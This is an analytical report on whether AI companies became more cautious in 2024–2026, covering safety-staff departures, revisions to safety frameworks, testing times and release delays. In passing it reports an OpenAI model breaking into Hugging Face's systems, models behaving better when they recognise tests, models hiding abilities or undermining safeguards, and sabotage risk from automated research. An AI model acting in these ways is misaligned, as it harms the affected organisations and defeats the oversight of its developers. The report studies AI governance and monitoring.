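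Suppose that in early 2024 someone thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI was giving less priority to catastrophic risk. Suppose also that a wave of exits like the one that followed had a 60% chance of happening if it was, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The exits are then three times as likely if OpenAI was giving the risk less priority, so they raise the odds from even to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

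But the board conflict, Anthropic's recruiting and the reorganisation could have led people to leave even if OpenAI's priorities hadn't changed. Allowing for them might raise the chance of seeing these departures under unchanged priorities from 20% to 40%. The ratio would then fall from 3 to 1.5, and the observer would move from 50% to 60%, a small change for such a dramatic year. Someone who trusted OpenAI more, and initially put the chance of declining priorities at only 20%, would move to 43% with a ratio of 3 and to 27% with a ratio of 1.5.

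Applying the ratio again for each person who left would be a mistake, because the exits were not independent. They shared causes, and some of them caused others. Leike's resignation, for example, led to the end of his team, which gave his colleagues a new reason to go. Treating the fourteen exits as independent, at 1.5 each, would turn even odds into a probability of over 99%.

Evidence about computing power probably deserves a higher likelihood ratio. If OpenAI was four times as likely to refuse the Superalignment team's requests if safety was becoming a lower priority than if it wasn't, an observer who was 60% confident of such a decline would become 86% confident after learning of the refusals. All these inputs are guesses, but they show why the number of departures matters less than the information that came out with them, including Leike's posts and the account from Kahn's sources.

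### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Former employees' public statements are not a fair sample of what they thought. A polite farewell from before late May 2024 is weak evidence that the employee had no complaints, because OpenAI's exit agreements could have made voicing them very expensive. This makes the early record too favourable to OpenAI.

The Obsolete Newsletter suggested another reason departing employees might be polite. Public criticism puts pressure on a company, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. Someone who thinks the leadership can still be persuaded may prefer to keep quiet so that good people continue to apply. Brundage's resignation prompted the idea, though the newsletter granted that he might really have had few complaints.

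Self-selection makes the record of departures look worse for OpenAI than it should. People who leave angry have a reason to write a long post, and journalists have a reason to report it, while those who leave happily for a new job have little to say. Employees who stay because the safety work is going well don't appear in a list of departures. Kokotajlo admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that their reasons matched his.

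Nobody knows which bias is larger, but the change in OpenAI's policy allows a partial test. If almost everyone who left had been unhappy but kept quiet for fear of losing equity, people who left after May 2024 should have been much more critical than those who left earlier. Some, such as Wu, did criticise the company, but Schulman said in August that its leaders had been very committed to alignment research. He had already announced his move to a competitor and had no obvious need to flatter them.

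### OpenAI's loss and the industry's

Leike and Schulman stayed in the industry when they moved to Anthropic. If Anthropic gave Leike more chips than OpenAI did, his move may have increased the total amount of safety research. It could still have made the world less safe, since someone at Anthropic can't stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Kokotajlo and Brundage gave up their influence inside one frontier developer to speak more freely about all of them.

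Later job moves show how hard it is to separate "safety staff" from other employees. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines, an AI start-up. In the summer of 2026 The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A tally of safety departures would have counted her exit as a loss of caution at OpenAI, but her return is not clearly a gain, because recursive self-improvement is one of the most dangerous kinds of AI research.

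### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Safety staff kept leaving, at first mainly from OpenAI. Steven Adler, who had led safety research there for product launches and more speculative future systems, left in late 2024 after four years. In posts quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that "no lab has a solution to AI alignment today" and that racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. He did not accuse OpenAI in those posts of neglecting his work.

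In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the group that inherited some of the AGI Readiness team's projects and had moved its seven members elsewhere. OpenAI called the change routine, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. The closure probably had little effect on technical safety, because the team's main job, according to Data Phoenix, was to explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, though the team also checked whether the company's operations were consistent with that mission. Still, in under two years OpenAI had closed three groups concerned with its long-term purpose or risks.

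Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and left that July after nearly nine years. He told staff that no single incident prompted his decision, according to a Wired report summarised in AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, Weng's successor as head of safety systems, resigned the same month, after OpenAI had placed its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, who runs OpenAI's research, said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, much as the company had argued in 2024. But in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". His admission is better evidence of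 pressure on safety work than Heidecke's resignation, because it came from a manager with no reason to exaggerate the problem.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left OpenAI that summer too. So did the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who was ill. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the wider turnover mostly to strategy ahead of an expected share sale. One of its sources called the departures a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The safety exits are weaker evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety when the head of sales left within weeks of them.

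Anthropic, which had gained from the departures of 2024, later had critics of its own. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that he didn't give a specific reason for leaving.

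Entrepreneur presents Sharma's exit as part of a wave, along with the resignations of Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI and two co-founders from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. The xAI founders, however, were not safety staff, and the article reports no safety complaint from either of them, so their exits add almost nothing to the case.

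The most damaging resignation for Anthropic came in September 2026 from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reported that he left two months before his equity was due to vest, so resigning cost him money. Two senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported some of what he said, which makes it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee.

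Within a week, two members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team announced that they had left too. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), Josh Engels wrote that he had enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He had joined METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that his colleague Bilal Chughtai urged companies to slow down, share more information and coordinate. Both were worried mainly about the pace of the industry.

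The departures were less sudden than the timing of the announcements suggests. Engels announced his departure about three weeks after leaving, so he had left before Coxon's post. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after that post, which gave other leavers an audience they would not have had in August. Publicity can produce a cluster of announcements even if people are leaving at a steady rate.

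None of these reports gives a starting and a final number of staff, as Kokotajlo did, so we can't tell whether safety staff were leaving faster in 2026 than in 2024. The closest figures cover AI researchers and advanced engineers in general. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 of them for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7, according to data from the firm Zeki published in Fortune (2026). DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the latest year went to a competitor, Anthropic.

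The complaints changed, however. Leike and Kokotajlo blamed OpenAI, whereas Adler, Engels and Chughtai blamed a race that no company could safely leave on its own. Coxon blamed both the race and the companies in it. This change fits better with the view that competition makes all AI companies less cautious than with the view that the problem was limited to one company.

It also fits the less gloomy explanation that more people will leave as models become more frightening, even if their employers are as careful as before or somewhat more careful. In the worked example, this raises the chance of a wave of exits at a company whose priorities have not declined, and so lowers the ratio. A resignation in late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that the employer has become careless than a similar one in early 2024 would have been, though it may be stronger evidence that the danger has grown.

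### How far the lesson of 2024 extends

The main reason to expect companies to become more careful is that visible danger persuades people. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 could not test this, because no OpenAI model had yet broken into another company's systems and most of what worried the safety staff was still a forecast. Its conduct is also consistent with the plan of hurrying early and slowing down late, since a company following that plan would have put products first in 2024.

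The broken computing pledge is more informative, because it was a promise and it lasted less than a year. A promise to slow down near AGI would be hard to keep for the same reasons, with much more money at stake. This is a good reason to give little weight to such promises from OpenAI unless someone outside the company can enforce them. It is only a weak reason to distrust Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which had made different promises under different leaders.

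The departures could also affect later decisions by leaving fewer people inside OpenAI who would argue for a delay. How much this matters depends on whether worried staff can slow a company down. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's employees had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's employees understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. If he is right, OpenAI might still have raced even if it had kept all 30 of its AGI safety staff.

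## Did the companies' safety rules and testing become stricter?

If Coxon is right that OpenAI would have raced even with all its safety staff, only written rules could have held it back, since they can outlast the people who argued for them. Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that ties required safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks in their own rules.

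### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a typical procedure. For biological weapons, it works roughly like this:

1. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. They set capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives real help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the laboratory work itself through connected equipment.
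3. They run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. A score above a level they chose beforehand suggests that the model may have reached a threshold.
4. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for slower research, such as laboratory studies.
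5. If the model is High, staff propose safeguards, measure how well they work and estimate the remaining risk. They may train the model to refuse, monitor users or give access only to trusted people. If the model is Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model.
6. The group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

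A company can loosen such a policy without removing any safeguard, by raising a threshold, testing less often or accepting weaker evidence. A fair comparison therefore has to go clause by clause. In the tables below, a change is "tighter" if it demands more of the company or takes effect sooner, "looser" if it demands less or takes effect later, and "different" if it could make the policy either tighter or looser.

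### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced beyond its ability to follow the safety procedures. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

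| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| October 2024 | Staff must argue that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of running tests named in advance | Different |
| October 2024 | AI that can copy itself and survive unaided now triggers more testing, not stronger safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter |
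| October 2024 | Anthropic may relax its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Looser |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping states develop weapons | Tighter |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause | Looser |
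| February 2026 | Security against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the whole industry | Looser |
| February 2026 | Higher threshold for automated AI research | Looser |
| February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, including on some unreleased models | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can require an outside review | Tighter |
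| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, instead of everyone with regular clearance | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from a public report | Tighter |

In October 2024 Anthropic also admitted to some lapses under the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In response to the delay, Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of tests, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The argument is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company can respond to breaking a rule by relaxing it.

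In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", and that these tests, meant to show that a model was getting close to ASL-4, were still missing.

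Anthropic had dropped the promise on March 31, about seven weeks before the launch. Its stated reason, in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic was right that it had disclosed the change, though only in a document few people would read. But the loss of the warning tests matters more than the change of terminology, because tests fixed in advance would have made it harder to decide later that a model was "not yet dangerous".

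In practice, Anthropic became stricter at the same time. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure they were needed, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The protections included stronger security against theft of the model and separate AI systems to detect dangerous requests and answers.

### What became of the promise to pause

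Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if it alone stopped development, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the same reasoning as in the race models, although Anthropic had hoped to lead a race to the top.

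Another of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy was that the old one gave staff an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Staff might report more honestly under a policy with milder consequences.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless.

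Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but became more positive, particularly because they thought Anthropic's new risk reports and public list of safety goals would make it more transparent. They also preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They wrote that whether the revision did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. They still thought something had been lost, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They expected a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead to attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

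An appendix to the 2026 policy includes a conditional version of the promise. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary.

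The first condition puts the saved-lead argument in writing and fixes the trigger in advance, as a company would if it sincerely planned to slow down late. But when leading developers are only a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lasting lead. The second condition fails if even one competitor is careless. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, so pausing is now mostly at the company's discretion.

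### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

The old policy set a lower threshold for automated AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. However, Anthropic had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by stronger models without waiting for a firm answer on whether they had crossed the old threshold, and it published one on February 10.

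A model meets the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

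Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

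On November 10 Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement. Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, since the company admitted that it had sometimes recognised such acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic removed the relevant figures from what METR could publish.

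The determination obliges Anthropic to carry out the plans in its policy. Anthropic must record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its reports to outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and include that companies make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone. A separate policy on the pace of development is due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

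### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas. The April 2025 version changed most of the important clauses.

| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | High models allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Different |
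| Further development | Only if risk is "high" or lower after safeguards | Stops at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Different |
| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective computing power | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | Looser |
| Persuading people at scale | One of the four areas | Removed | Looser |
| Critical hacking ability | Can exploit flaws in all software | Can exploit flaws in many well-defended critical systems | Tighter |
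| Critical research ability | Can do AI research entirely alone | Surpasses human scientists, or sustains five times the 2024 pace for months | Looser |
| Models that hide abilities or undermine safeguards | No separate category | New research areas, with planned responses | Tighter |
| Careless rivals | No clause | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Looser |

OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

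Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier. Its version was broader in one respect, because it applied even when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. Under OpenAI's conditions, if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be the more careful of the two. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

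OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as stronger and clearer. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that it was better than the old one, especially because it covered the danger of misaligned models that OpenAI used only internally. But the site still called it "totally inadequate" because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI said that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards followed Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to cover drew partly on Meta's. These are cases of companies copying safety practices, but OpenAI also adopted an exception for careless rivals, which it either copied or arrived at independently.

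Legislation restored at least part of what OpenAI had removed. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice. One of the framework's four risk areas is harmful manipulation, which overlaps with persuasion, the category OpenAI had dropped. However, companies keep these legal documents separate from their voluntary policies, which can go further and are easier to change. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's legal framework contains nothing binding on models it uses internally.

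### OpenAI's rules after the summer of 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so in time. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI paused some work, as its rules implied it should, but it had reached the threshold before deciding what safeguards would be good enough.

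The rules OpenAI then introduced were much stricter than those of 2025. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists practical measures such as tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and a live monitor that can stop a run automatically. The guidelines did not cover the use or release of finished models.

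OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extended the approach. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools. OpenAI admitted that the requirements slow its releases. One weakness is that decisions "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear when the group must be involved.

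OpenAI tightened these rules soon after its own model attacked Hugging Face, as one would expect if visible danger makes companies more careful. But both OpenAI and Anthropic weakened promises about future models as those models came closer and the promises became more expensive to keep, which fits the opposite expectation that companies become less careful as powerful AI approaches. They mostly strengthened their protections against dangers they had already seen.

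### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's oldest safety rule is in its April 2018 Charter, which predates any safety framework. OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. OpenAI planned to agree on the details case by case, and suggested that the promise could take effect when the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

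That trigger may already have been met. Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026, and Amodei estimated that the leading developers were only a few months apart. If both are right, at least one rival probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could argue that it is ahead, or that no rival is value-aligned enough, and the Charter names nobody else who could decide whether the trigger has been met.

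In April 2026, Altman set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work in *Our principles*, without mentioning the Charter. He neither repeated nor withdrew the Charter's promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, he wrote that he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. This could lead to a joint slowdown, which the Charter does not mention, but it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to the promise to stop competing, so it seems unwise to rely on that promise.

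### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and mostly extended it in later revisions. In February 2025 the company added recommended security levels and a section on models that might deceive their developers. That September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind also noted in the February version that some safeguards would be much less effective if other developers did not adopt them, which is a milder form of the argument Anthropic made later.

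In its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta promised not to release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a "critical" one. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control.

xAI published a draft the same month, missed its own deadline for the final version and released it in August. One of its tests for loss of control was that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark of honesty. A precise number is easy to check, but a model could pass this test and still be very dishonest. All three companies had stricter written rules at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024, but only because none of them had a published framework to begin with.

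### Less time, better tools?

Testing times at OpenAI fell sharply. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but staff had nine days to test GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether GPT-4o was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing had shrunk from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

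OpenAI argued in its defence that automated tests had made the process more efficient. In its 2025 framework, it said that new training methods let it improve models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. Slower studies would occasionally check that the automated tests still measured the right things, and a new model could reuse the safeguards of a similar earlier one.

Some later evidence from Anthropic supports this. The company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. It set a goal of building an internal method that found as many serious jailbreaks as all of them combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared an automated system with several months of the outsiders' work on its biological weapons safeguards, and met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Days of automated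 testing may be better than months of human effort for a well-defined task like this.

The argument is weaker for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model agree with almost anything users told it, and OpenAI had to withdraw the update. Shortly before, according to Obsolete, an employee had boasted that the company had never shipped to that product line so quickly. OpenAI later admitted that its release tests had not measured flattery, so running them for longer might not have helped. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, and OpenAI told developers to track this problem in its September 2026 guidelines. The best approach is probably to run fast automated tests on every model and have people investigate more slowly the ones that are clearly stronger than before. OpenAI's framework allows for this,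 but leaves the human investigation to the Safety Advisory Group's discretion.

### What outsiders can see

Several companies released important models in 2025 without the usual safety documents. Google published nothing on the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks after its release, and the first report, in April, contained little detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that month because the company did not consider it a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

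Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than the law's model-by-model approach by assessing the company's overall risk and covering some models that only its staff use. The company must also explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way.

Outside testers have also gained access. METR noted that it tested o3 in April 2025 in a relatively short time and with simple tools. For its 2026 review of Anthropic, METR received a private version of the Risk Report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic's policy did not automatically require that review, because the company did not yet consider the policy's threshold met. Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether they mattered to the findings. This is a clear improvement,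 though it depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

### Staff and spending

Companies publish few figures that would show whether a growing share of their effort goes to safety. Rohin Shah and his colleagues wrote in August 2024 that Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That is a total increase of about 90%, but without the size of the company's whole research staff over the same period, readers can't calculate the team's share.

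Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For work that AI agents were driving, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research needs people more than computing power. The 6% figure is hard to compare with the 1% to 2% that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received, because one covers a whole company and the other a single team. There is also no earlier Anthropic figure to show a trend.

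The same article shows some results of this effort. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people.

New monitoring at OpenAI added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This is one of the better pieces of evidence that OpenAI became more careful in 2026, since the company could have used that computing power for research or customers. Some of the monitoring also protects OpenAI from lawsuits and embarrassment, which makes it easier to accept than a measure that only reduces the risk of a remote catastrophe.

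### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has graded the companies since December 2024. For its AI Safety Index, staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. The average is the company's overall grade, on the American school scale of A to F.

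| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Every company's grade in the index rose over the year, but a rise of one step may reflect changes in the method more than changes in the company. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third, and the panel also changed. The grades also depend heavily on published evidence, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing what it already does. This may explain how OpenAI rose from D+ to C in the same months that it shortened its testing and dropped persuasion from its framework.

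The grades for existential safety are more relevant because they concern the danger that both expectations are about. No company scored above a D in that area in either 2025 edition, even though several expected to build AGI within a few years.

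## Do companies give up speed when their models look dangerous?

Accepting a delay is stronger evidence of caution than any policy or grade. AI developers have publicly held back models or training at least ten times since 2019, for periods of about a week to nine months.

### Three early delays

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built and published a similar model. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since GPT-2 was not a product. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and in hindsight the model was fairly harmless.

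Anthropic probably gave up much more when it held back its first Claude model in 2022. It did so to avoid starting a race, not in response to anything the model had done. By the time it released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world.

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, rivals were hurrying to present their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to wait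 "painful". The episode shows that safety staff could delay a launch at a bad moment for the business, but because the tests came out well, Anthropic never had to decide whether to wait for months.

### Four months for Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic held its model Claude Mythos back from general sale for months because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April the company gave a preview version to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, discussed the cyber risks that the preview had revealed.

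Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very sceptical of Anthropic's safety claims, cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this is one of the largest concessions to safety by any developer. Anthropic also acted on test results, without waiting for an attack.

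The estimate is Amodei's own, though, and he published it months later. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to limit the release, since a very large model is expensive to run for millions of customers. Anthropic gave up sales and some of its public lead, but it may not have given up any research speed, because a restricted release does not stop a company's own staff from using the model to help build the next one.

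### OpenAI stops and restarts

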